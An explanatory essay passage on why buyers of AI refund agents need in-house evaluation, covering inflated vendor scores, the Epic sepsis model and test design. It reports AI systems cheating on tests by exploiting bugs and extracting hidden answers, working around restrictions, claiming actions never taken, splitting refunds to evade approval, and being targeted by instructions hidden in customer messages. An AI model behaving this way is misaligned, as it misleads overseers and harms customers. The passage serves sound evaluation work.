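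The refund agent runs in a third harness, the vendor's. If the vendor advertises Astra's score but that harness discards the model's reasoning after each step, the retailer may get performance closer to the lower figure.

### What counts as a success

Changing the scoring rule can affect a result even more than changing the harness. Before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested the model on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

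Sol often cheated. By cheating, METR means that the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR could treat these attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
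| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. Its usual rule makes sense for most buyers, who would not want to pay for answers obtained by cheating. But a vendor could choose another rule, and a buyer who saw only "71 hours" could not tell which rule the vendor had used.

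The same problem can come up in ordinary customer service. If the refund agent closes a difficult case by telling the customer to write in again, a vendor that counts closed cases will record a success, as will one whose grader reads only the agent's last message. The 94% could include hundreds of such cases a month even if no one falsified a number.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result and understood the review to be about confidential information. But it warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public material, and it tells the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. When a vendor provides an outside evaluation, the buyer should therefore ask who could have stopped its publication.

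### The best of ten

A vendor can also inflate a score just by trying several things and keeping the best. If the refund vendor tests ten versions of the agent's instructions on 200 cases each, their scores will differ by luck even if every version would get 90% of requests right in the long run.

The usual measure of that luck is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a score and the true rate. For a true rate *p* and *n* cases it is

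√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.9 × 0.1/200) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. One version might get 88% and another 92%. If the runs are independent, the highest of ten scores lies on average about 1.54 standard errors above the truth, which comes to 3.3 points. (That assumes the scores follow a bell curve. An exact calculation gives 3.1.) The vendor picks the winner and reports about 93% for an agent that gets 90% right.

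A single run would reach 94% about 3 times in 100, while the best of ten runs would reach it about 28 times in 100. In Esposito and Zhang's terms, the vendor has turned noise into bias. Luck would average out if the vendor reported every run, but reporting only the highest consistently inflates the score.

The size of the effect depends on how the vendor tests. If all ten versions face the same 200 cases, an easy batch raises all the scores together, so luck does less to separate the winner from the rest. With 2,000 cases, the best score from ten independent runs would be only about one point too high. If some versions really are better, part of the winner's lead is real. The vendor can remove nearly all of the excess by testing the winner once more on new cases and publishing that score instead.

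*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. If 27 variants were equally good, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average.

OpenAI openly does a version of this. The launch post for Astra carried the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. In ARC Prize's results with the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% across six effort levels. The highest level gave 98.6%, so reporting the best score, which came from a lower level, would add 1.3 points. That difference hardly matters there, but it could decide a comparison between two refund agents.

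Forlini also found that OpenAI had changed several figures after publishing the post. Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers with made-up content, went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. A cyber-security score for Sol rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI said it might reverse the change because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford suspected that OpenAI had been re-running tests to get better numbers. OpenAI said it was correcting its estimates and that most evaluations vary by a few points. Some of the changes helped Anthropic, a competitor. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that late revisions are normal because the model and the test settings are still changing.

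Chen's explanation is plausible, but an outsider can't check it. Reuel and Hardy noted that OpenAI's system card did not give the number of items in the hallucination test. Chance could plausibly account for a move from 4.2% to 2% if the test had 200 items, but not if it had 10,000.

### The case for trusting the vendor

A developer's tests of its own products can be useful, though some people conclude that they are worth very little. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) compare a developer that runs such tests to a company that audits its own accounts. (Their firm, Forum AI, builds independent evaluations, so it has a commercial interest too.) But companies write their own accounts, and investors find them useful. Auditors check those accounts rather than rewriting them. Goldfarb and colleagues also grant that developers' evaluations of their own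 models are often sophisticated and transparent.

A vendor also has evidence that a buyer can't collect. Suppose the refund agent makes a particular mistake once in every 20,000 requests. The retailer would see it about twice a month and might dismiss both as accidents. A vendor with a hundred customers of the same size would see it about 200 times a month, if they let it collect their records. The vendor can also look inside the agent, change one part at a time and test again the same afternoon.

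Renewals also give a vendor a financial reason to test its agent well. A vendor that sells a bad agent may lose the customer within a year, and customers talk to each other. But this incentive is much stronger for failures the customer is likely to notice. The retailer will notice double payments but perhaps not wrongful refusals, so the vendor loses little by missing the refusals.

The best evidence that developers take their own tests seriously is that they have acted on the results to their own disadvantage. In August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, after it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In September it shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's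 head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had improved in other ways, such as being less likely to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

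These are the faults a retailer would most want someone to catch. An agent that issues a refund without authority, or reports one it never issued, is worse than one that stops and calls a clerk. OpenAI found these faults without any buyer's help and gave up a major launch.

It is unclear how far this applies to the refund vendor. OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny after several incidents that summer, and it had other models to sell. A small company with one product and a year's cash would find the same decision much harder, and buyers would probably never hear about it, whatever the company decided.

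A vendor's tests can also miss problems even when the vendor acts in good faith. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model the company had trained to work alone for very long periods. When a limited group of staff began using it, the model sometimes kept working around restrictions where earlier models would have stopped. Tests before deployment had not flagged this behaviour. OpenAI had designed its older tests for shorter tasks, and each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not.

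OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory before letting staff use the model again. In a small replay of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company deserves credit for publishing this. But its testers, who are among the best funded in the world, had missed the faults until its own staff put the model to work, as a deploying firm would. A buyer should therefore not assume that an honest vendor with a clean test report has found everything.

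### What a buyer may infer from the score

A vendor's score is most useful when it is bad. The vendor has every reason to present its agent well, so a buyer can believe the weaknesses it admits. If the retailer has already decided that it cannot accept 2,400 failed refunds a month, it can reject the agent that scored 94% without paying for a trial.

If 94% would be good enough, the retailer should assume that the true rate is somewhat lower, even on the vendor's own cases. How much lower depends on how many versions the vendor tested and on how many cases, which the vendor knows and can easily share. If the vendor picked the best of ten equally good versions, each tested independently on 200 cases, a true rate of about 91% would typically produce a score of 94%, and the retailer would face about 3,600 failures a month. If the vendor tested only one version, on 5,000 cases, luck would hardly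 affect the score, and the retailer could turn to the scoring rule.

Small differences between vendors' scores mean very little. An agent that scored 92% may be better than one that scored slightly higher if its vendor used harder cases or a stricter scoring rule.

The retailer can learn a lot by asking how many cases the vendor used, how it chose them, how many versions it tried, and whether it tested the winner again on new cases and is selling that same version. It can also ask what counted as a success and who or what decided, since an AI grader may favour models from its own family. Most usefully, it can ask to see the failures, because a needless hand-over to a clerk lowers the score as much as a payment to a stranger. A score of 94% on 200 cases means only twelve failures, which someone who knows refunds could read in an hour.

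Premise 2 is therefore true, but it doesn't by itself show that the retailer needs an evaluator. It justifies giving the vendor's results less weight and asking some questions, all of which a careful purchasing manager could ask. Good answers would give the retailer a fair estimate of how the agent performs on the vendor's cases, which may be quite unlike the retailer's own.

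## Why results from the vendor's tests may not hold in the firm

Suppose the refund vendor has answered all of those questions well. It tested one version of the agent on new cases, used a scoring rule the retailer would have chosen, and got 94%. The third premise is that even this score may be wrong for the retailer. The retailer's customers may bring a different mix of cases, and the agent may do better or worse at the retailer than in the vendor's test on the same kind of case. If the vendor shares its results for each kind of case, the retailer can correct for the mix with simple arithmetic, but someone has to run the agent at the retailer to learn whether it performs differently on the same kind of case.

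### The task mix

An agent's task mix is the proportions in which different kinds of case reach it. Its overall success rate, S, is the sum, over all kinds of case, of each kind's share times the success rate on it:

S = Σ wᵢrᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of cases of kind *i*, and rᵢ is the agent's success rate on those cases. Suppose the vendor's other customers mostly sell clothes, while the retailer sells glassware and small electronics, which break more often and cause more arguments.

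| Kind of case | Agent's success rate | Share in the vendor's tests | Share at the retailer | Failures a month at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple returns | 98% | 80% | 50% | 400 |
| Damaged goods | 85% | 15% | 30% | 1,800 |
| Disputes | 60% | 5% | 20% | 3,200 |
| Overall | | 94.2% success | 86.5% success | 5,400 |

The agent performs exactly as well on every kind of case as the vendor said. But at the retailer it would fail about 3,060 more times a month than one would expect from the vendor's overall rate, and well over half of its failures would be in disputes.

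*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes the same correction for public benchmarks, many of which give every task equal weight. It suggests weighting tasks by how often they come up in use. The paper also mentions weighting by stakes, which would suit a retailer that loses more from a mishandled dispute than a mishandled return.

In practice, success rates can differ widely between kinds of case. In a survey of 497 customers, Gartner (2023), a research and advisory company, found that chatbot users resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Those chatbots were much weaker than today's agents, so the percentages are out of date. Customers in the survey were also hardly more likely to use a chatbot for a return than for a billing dispute, so a firm can't count on customers to bring an agent only the cases it handles well.

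The mix of cases can also change which agent a firm should buy. Suppose a rival agent succeeds on 94% of simple returns, 88% of damaged goods and 80% of disputes. It would score 92.4% on the vendor's mix and look worse than the vendor's agent, but at the retailer it would score 89.4% and fail about 1,160 fewer times a month. *OmniStepBench* (2026) tested 42 models on 233 tasks and found that their ranking depended on the kind of work. It warns against treating its overall results as a universal ranking.

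Before running any test, the retailer could decide to send every dispute to a clerk. The agent would then handle 32,000 requests a month with a success rate of 93.1%, close to the vendor's figure. But the clerks would have 8,000 disputes to settle, which might defeat the purpose of buying the agent. Gartner (2026) similarly advises starting customer-service chatbots on the issues they have a proven record of resolving, and adding others only once performance is reliable.

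This correction is only as accurate as the vendor's rate for each kind of case, and the rates that matter most to the retailer may be the least certain. If the vendor tested 200 cases in the proportions above, only ten were disputes. Six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 83%. That uncertainty alone would put the retailer's overall rate between 81% and 91%. The categories may also be too broad. If disputes at the clothes shops are mostly about late parcels, while the retailer's are mostly about who broke the glass, the vendor's 60% may not apply to the retailer.

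### When the success rates themselves change

With w′ and r′ for the retailer's own shares and success rates, the full gap between its result, S′, and the vendor's is:

S′ − S = Σ(w′ᵢ − wᵢ)rᵢ + Σw′ᵢ(r′ᵢ − rᵢ)

The left-hand sum is the effect of the mix, which is −7.65 percentage points in the example. The right-hand sum is the effect of changed success rates. If the agent succeeded on only 75% of the retailer's damaged-goods cases and 50% of its disputes, the overall success rate would fall another five points, adding 2,000 failures a month. Reweighting the vendor's results could not reveal this drop, because r′ can be measured only at the retailer.

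Almost anything the retailer adds to the agent system can change success rates. The retailer's order records may lack delivery dates, so the agent can't tell whether the time limit for a return has passed. Its payment system may be slow to confirm a payment, and the agent may assume the payment failed and pay again. If the vendor tested the agent with permission to read warehouse records and the retailer withholds that permission, the agent has less evidence for checking a customer's claim that a parcel arrived empty.

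The firm's returns policy can also cause problems. In *We put 10 AI support agents to work at the same company* (2026), the software-review company G2 ran ten vendors' agents in one simulated business, with the same policy, customer database and tools. Performance varied by up to a factor of two, and some agents struggled with a one-page policy. Because the test used only one business, it doesn't show how much an agent's performance varies between businesses. But an agent that struggles with one page will probably also struggle with a longer policy full of exceptions.

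A component that works well alone can also work badly inside a larger system. *LLM4LLM* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent rewrote one layer of an image-recognition model to make it faster. The new layer was much faster when tested by itself, but the whole model ran slower with it. In the isolated test, the layer had to fetch its input from memory. Inside the model, the preceding layer had just produced that input, so it was still in the processor's fast cache, which favoured the original version. The experiment measured computing speed, so it is only an analogy for refunds, but it shows that an accurate test of a component in isolation can still lead to the wrong choice.

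When a result does change, the score alone is not enough to explain why. In *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) ran two complete agent systems on the same 100 tasks. One finished 31% and the other 25%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers could not compare the systems' individual parts. A retailer whose agent did worse than expected would need to read the trajectories to find out whether the cause was a missing date or a slow payment system.

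### Errors over many steps

Small local differences matter more when a task takes many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It completes a task of *n* steps with probability 0.99ⁿ. A refund that takes five steps at the vendor's other customers would succeed 95.1% of the time. If the retailer's older systems require twelve steps, the rate falls to 88.6%. If those systems also reduce the success rate of each step to 98%, it falls to 78.5%.

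This assumes the steps are independent. In practice, an agent may notice a mistake and correct it. But errors can also compound when later decisions depend on a false belief about an earlier step, as Salman and colleagues point out. For example, an agent that opens the wrong order will probably get every later step wrong too.

Firms can limit the damage by having a person step in early. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners, in which 68% of agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. The refund agent has no such check below $200.

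### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of a vendor's result failing to hold comes from hospitals and predates today's agents. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many American hospitals, offered them a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals used the model.

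The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all stays.

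University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, on why their results differed from Epic's. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The researchers used a clinical definition and left out scores that came after treatment had begun. There is no sign that Epic lied, and Singh said its analysis was not wrong, but he considered its definition of sepsis imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

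A refund vendor could make the same mistake in good faith. If it tested its agent on old cases that clerks had already labelled "damaged in transit", the labels would have given the agent part of the answer. At the retailer, the agent would start with a customer's vague message and a blurry photograph.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, saying the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that each hospital should do before using the model. A different threshold would change the numbers of missed patients and false alarms, but not the AUROC, which covers every threshold. Epic's defence also supports much of the third premise, since a product that needs tuning at each hospital also needs someone there to check the result.

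The Michigan study changed both the hospital and the definition of sepsis, so it cannot show how much the hospital mattered. A later study of the same model at nine hospitals is better evidence. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's AUROC in that study ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish in people who are already very ill.

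### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals could train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86. The AUROCs at the four health systems were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, so this time the vendor's headline result held up well.

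The details that staff would notice varied much more. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, while another could set it at 37. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at those thresholds had sepsis. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could have given its nurses far too many alerts or missed many more sepsis cases.

Local routines mattered too, because the model can't make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and some hospitals get the results later than others. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and before a result was available, compared with 10% at Emory, another of the four. The researchers left these patients out of the accuracy figures, so a hospital could have a good AUROC and still get no useful warning for many of its patients.

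All four systems had tuned the model on their own records first, so the study can't show how well it works without tuning. A hospital that skips this step should not expect the same results.

A model's measured performance still depends on how success is defined. A separate study, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Boston and beyond, without showing clinicians the scores. On the same 198,494 visits, its AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the study used.

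The mix of patients also mattered. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the model scored 0.92 for patients the emergency department sent home, who made up 68% of visits, but only 0.75 for those it admitted. (An AUROC also compares patients across groups, so the task-mix formula doesn't apply to it exactly.) The overall figure would have misled a hospital that wanted the model mainly for admitted patients.

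### Expected and realised benefits

These models only produce scores, and published comparisons of one AI agent at several firms are much rarer. The nearest evidence is *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026), a review of studies that compared the expected and measured benefits of AI tools.

*The Case for In-House Evaluation of AI Agents Built by Others* cites a randomised trial by METR in which 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They expected AI tools to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with the tools. Afterwards they still believed the tools had saved them 20% of their time. In another trial, developers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a standard, self-contained task 56% faster. Lobentanzer attributes the difference to the complexity of the work. A vendor that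 tested only standard, self-contained tasks could honestly report a large benefit that experienced staff working on their own projects would not get.

The METR trial used older tools, from early 2025. Salman and colleagues note that a later METR study gave raw estimates consistent with a speedup from newer agents, but problems with selecting participants and measuring time prevented a firm estimate. The earlier trial is therefore better evidence that people misjudge how much AI tools help in their own work than that current agents slow them down.

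In medicine, the review covers a trial at UCLA with 238 doctors and two AI scribes, which listen to appointments and draft the notes. One scribe, Nabla, cut time spent on notes by 9.5%. The other, Microsoft's DAX, showed no statistically significant effect, although Microsoft had advertised an average saving of five minutes per appointment. Microsoft's figure covers more than note-writing, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the trial's. The doctors also used the scribes in only about a third of appointments, and roughly 15% never used theirs. Low use limits how much a firm can benefit from a tool, even if the tool works well.

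Lobentanzer also cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations agreed with a panel of cancer specialists in up to 96% of lung cancer cases, according to IBM. A Korean hospital found strict agreement in 48.9% of colon cancer cases. The difference in cancers weakens this comparison, and the hospital's figure rose to 65.8% when the researchers included treatments that Watson listed "for consideration". But local treatment guidelines and insurance rules accounted for part of the gap, and a vendor's tests elsewhere would not have included them.

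One comparison in the review covers the same tool at two firms. Developers with access to Copilot completed between 12.9% and 21.8% more code changes a week at Microsoft, but only 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture, a consultancy. The researchers warned that the estimates were imprecise and that many developers had not used the tool, so the gap may be partly due to chance.

The review is one author's selection of studies, and many of the tools in it are not agents. It also often compares a measured result with what users or marketers expected rather than with a careful vendor test. It therefore supports the third premise less directly than the sepsis studies do. Its most useful point for the retailer is about staff, since clerks who distrusted the refund agent might recheck every refund even if it reached 94%. At one minute each, that would take 667 hours a month, the work of about four full-time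 clerks.

### Would a more general model need less local testing?

Someone might object that much of this evidence concerns narrow or old systems. The first sepsis model was a fixed formula, while a modern language model can read an unfamiliar returns policy, handle a missing date and request clarification when uncertain. As models become more general, their success should depend less on where they are used.

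The arithmetic partly supports this. A change in the task mix can lower the overall success rate by at most the share of cases that moved times the gap between the highest and lowest success rates among case types. At the retailer, that limit is 30% of 38 points, or 11.4 points. If a better agent succeeded on 99.5% of simple returns, 99% of damaged goods and 98% of disputes, the retailer's mix would lower its overall success rate by only 0.3 points, or 120 extra failures a month.

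Current models are generally better at some kinds of task than others. *FDE-Bench* (2026) tested seven recent models on 136 tasks that involve configuring the software environment a program runs in. On average they solved 82.0% of the tasks that required a repair but only 51.3% of those that required building from scratch, and all seven did better on repairs. A firm that mostly builds new environments would get much less from any of these models than a firm that mostly repairs existing ones. In a separate run, Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, solved four of the ten tasks that all seven had failed, so better models do seem to fill some of the gaps.

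The best evidence for the objection would be a study that ran one agent at many firms, without local tuning and with the same definition of success. If results varied less between firms with each new generation of models, the need for local tests would be shrinking. The study would also have to cover rare and expensive failures, which an average can hide. The four-system study of the second sepsis model does not provide this evidence, because every hospital in it tuned the model locally.

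General ability also can't replace facts that the agent has no way to obtain. The retailer's clerks might always refund customers whose glassware arrives chipped, even without the photograph that the written policy requires. If nobody wrote this down, even a very capable agent will follow the policy and refuse. It might ask a clerk about the first such case, but only if the retailer has given it a way to ask.

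### When the vendor's results carry over

Patel and colleagues pooled outside tests of several Epic models and compared them with the company's own figures. Some of the company's figures held up much better than others:

| Epic model | Epic's AUROC | Pooled result of outside tests | Range across sites and patient groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (risk of intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
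| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |

Epic's figure for deterioration was almost exactly right on average. The lowest outside result for deterioration came from 500 patients with COVID, and the lowest for readmission came from 467 patients receiving antibiotics at home. Those groups differ from ordinary inpatients much as the retailer's disputes differ from simple returns. A hospital with ordinary patients could have used the deterioration figure as a rough guide.

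A vendor's comparison of two versions of its own agent may also hold in the firm better than either version's score. The second sepsis model beat the first at all four health systems, at every threshold. If a new agent does better on every kind of case, it will do better under any mix of cases, as long as both versions' success rates on each kind hold in the firm. The retailer can therefore put more trust in a vendor whose new version improved on simple returns, damaged goods and disputes alike than in one that reports only a higher average.

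The refund vendor's 94% is most likely to hold for the retailer if the vendor's other customers sell similar goods, use the same shop software and have similar returns policies, and if each refund takes only a few steps. The retailer can check much of this by looking at its own records and talking to the vendor. But another customer's good results are weaker evidence than they may seem. Gartner (2022) warned that comparing chatbot figures between organisations can mislead, because chatbots vary so much in design and complexity.

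If the conditions match, the retailer may need only a small test on its own cases to confirm the vendor's figure. Skipping even that test would be risky. Epic gave hospitals similar figures for its deterioration model and its first sepsis model, and the hospitals could not have told from those figures which model would perform as reported.

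## What an in-house evaluator checks, and how the tests are built

The fourth premise is that tests in the firm's own conditions can supply what the vendor's results leave out. The retailer's evaluator starts with the decision, which is whether to let the agent approve refunds of up to $200 without a clerk. The evaluator writes down the claims that would justify saying yes, for example that the agent does not pay strangers, and then designs a test that could prove each claim wrong. This is better than just running the agent on a few hundred refund requests and counting the failures, because the count might not show whether the agent should be allowed to approve refunds.

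Cuneo and colleagues list what the description of such a test should cover. For the claim that the agent doesn't pay twice, it might read:

| Part of the description | Refund example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent does not repeat a refund when the payment system is slow to confirm |
| Method | Run the agent on a copy of the payment system that delays its confirmations |
| Pass mark | No double payments |
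| Cases covered | Refunds of up to $200, including orders with several items |
| Workload | 150 requests an hour, as in the busiest week of December |
| Version | The vendor's September release, with the current returns policy |
| Uncertainty | How often double payments could still happen after a clean result |

An acceptance test is a test the agent must pass before launch. The evaluator sets the pass mark in advance because a manager keen to launch could easily argue afterwards that two double payments in 300 cases are acceptable.

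The decision also depends on what the firm would use instead of the agent. Cuneo and colleagues ask firms to name a credible alternative, such as conventional software or a service run by people. If the retailer's clerks get 92% of requests right, an agent that gets 90% right and replies within a minute might still be worth having. To measure the clerks' accuracy, the evaluator can give some of the test cases to clerks who have not seen the answers.

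### Finding out which claims matter

An evaluator who works alone will probably think of double payments but may not know what worries the clerks. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose finding out through context specification, which turns people's vague concerns about a system into defined things that someone can observe and measure. They call these constructs.

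The evaluator first reads documents such as policies, process maps and incident logs, then interviews the people who will decide on the system, use it or live with its effects. After the interviews, the evaluator groups their concerns, defines each one, and works out how the system's behaviour could lead to the outcome they fear. The evaluator records the results in a short document called the Context Brief, along with any open questions and whether each could be answered by a test on a computer or requires watching people at work.

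In the paper's example, a publicly owned rail operator wants to use a purchased tool to rank job applicants. Somebody asks whether employees rely on the tool too much, and this becomes the construct "over-reliance". The suggested mechanism is that screeners who are short of time accept the top-ranked candidates by default. The evaluator should therefore find out how often screeners overrule the ranking and in which direction, which running the tool on old applications could not show.

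At the retailer, a clerk might complain that the agent makes extra work. The evaluator could define this as rework and measure the minutes clerks spend reopening cases the agent had closed. If the evaluator interviews only the finance department, the list of criteria will probably include overpayments but not wrongful refusals. Holmes and colleagues want the process to include people whom the choice of criteria could disadvantage.

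The rail operator is hypothetical, and nobody has yet shown that the full process finds more than a few sensible conversations would. The process also needs accurate internal documents and skilled interviewers, which many organisations lack, according to the paper. But the conversations take little effort, and a retailer that skipped them could end up testing the wrong things, even if its tests were careful.

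### What to check

Cuneo and colleagues suggest using seven areas of risk to come up with checks: value, the agent's behaviour and authority, human impact, cybersecurity, privacy, resilience and legal duties. For the refund agent, these lead to about ten checks.

The most obvious thing to check is the outcome. The right amount should reach the right account once, and a customer who is owed nothing should get nothing. The evaluator also compares the outcome with what the agent told the customer. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three models from 2025 as customer-service agents and found that one, GPT-5, repeatedly promised an action once the customer had confirmed it and then never carried it out.

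Cao and colleagues separately score whether an agent's actions and its statements follow the firm's policy. Suppose the retailer accepts returns for 30 days. If the agent refuses a return on day 45 but tells the customer that the limit is 14 days, it has made the right decision but misstated the policy. The customer may later keep a faulty lamp 20 days after buying it because she believes it is too late to return it.

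An agent can follow the returns policy and still exceed its authority. Suppose a customer is owed $350, and a refund that large needs a clerk's approval. The agent could avoid the approval by paying two refunds of $175. Tests of authority therefore need cases just above the approval limit, and cases where breaking the rule would please the customer.

To test how the agent handles personal data, the evaluator might have a customer ask where the courier left a missing parcel, when the delivery record names the neighbour who took it in. The agent should help without giving out the neighbour's details, and should open only the records it needs. All three models that Cao and colleagues tested scored perfectly on protecting personal data, but ordinary customers rarely try to get someone else's address, so the retailer's tests should include some who do.

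Customer messages or attachments may contain text written to look like instructions from the retailer. The agent should treat this text as part of the customer's message and not follow it as instructions. Because no agent is likely to resist every attempt, the evaluator also checks whether the payment system would block a forbidden refund if the agent requested one. Cuneo and colleagues recommend this kind of separate enforcement for serious prohibitions wherever it is feasible. A retailer without a security team would have to hire outside specialists to design these tests.

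An agent also has to know when to hand a case to a person. In some test cases, the only right answer should be to stop, such as when two rules of the returns policy give opposite decisions on the same request. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests drawn from companies' own work, includes purchasing problems whose requirements contradict each other. Most responses made up a solution instead of reporting that none existed. When the refund agent hands over a case, it should give the clerk an accurate summary so that the customer doesn't have to explain everything again.

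An agent's tools can also fail. If the payment system doesn't respond, the agent should check whether the payment went through before trying again. If the order database is down, the agent should say so rather than guess the delivery date. An evaluator can cause these errors deliberately in a test copy of the systems, which is much quicker than waiting for them to happen.

To check whether the agent treats customers equally, the evaluator writes pairs of requests that differ only in the customer's name or in how fluent the customer's English is. The agent might approve both requests but ask one customer for extra proof, so the evaluator compares what the agent asks for as well as what it decides. The agent can also answer the same message differently on different days, so the evaluator runs each version several times.

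Cost includes the clerks' time as well as the vendor's fee. An agent with a fee of $0.30 a request that hands 10% of cases to clerks, at $4 of their time each, costs $0.70 a request in total. A rival with a $0.15 fee that hands over 20% costs $0.95. Speed can conflict with accuracy. In Cao and colleagues' retail tasks, GPT-5 took about two minutes per task, roughly four times as long as the other models, but succeeded most often.

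Finally, the retailer relies on its staff to catch some of the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent recommends a decision on each refund above $200 and a clerk approves or rejects it. The evaluator can add 40 wrong recommendations, based on closed cases, to the clerk's queue. If the clerk approves 18 of them, the approval step is a weak safeguard. Clerks should know that the firm runs such checks, but not which cases are false, and the test cases must not be able to trigger a real payment.

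### A correct refund by a forbidden route

Suppose the retailer requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before it opens an order. A customer writes about a broken vase, and the agent opens the order without asking who she is and refunds $80 to the card she used. She is the real customer and $80 is the correct amount, so the payment system contains the same entry it would if the agent had followed the rule. An evaluator who checks only the final state will pass the agent, but it may later discuss an order with a stranger who found a discarded delivery label.

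The trajectory shows the missing check. Cao and colleagues measured how often this difference matters on τ-bench, a public benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. They counted a success as clean only if the agent also followed policy, described the policy and the data correctly, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

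| Model | Shop: right result | Shop: right result, no violation | Airline: right result | Airline: right result, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the apparent successes involved a violation. On the shop tasks, a buyer would have preferred Mistral to Kimi based on results alone, but would have chosen Kimi after also checking how the agents got those results.

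The models are old and the rates are probably lower now. The grader was GPT-5, which was also the top-ranked model in the test. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that it had marked as violations and agreed with about 94% of them, but this does not show how many violations it missed. The rule also treats an unanswered question as seriously as a forbidden payment. A retailer would do better to sort violations by the severity it set in its risk assessment.

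Reading trajectories takes much longer than checking a payment record. It can also make an evaluator too strict, since there is usually more than one acceptable way to settle a refund. For example, the agent may look at the photograph before or after it looks at the order. The test should specify which steps are required or forbidden and leave the rest open. An evaluator also has to compare what the agent said with what the tools returned, because the tool calls may all look correct even though the agent quoted the wrong delivery date.

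### Building the test set

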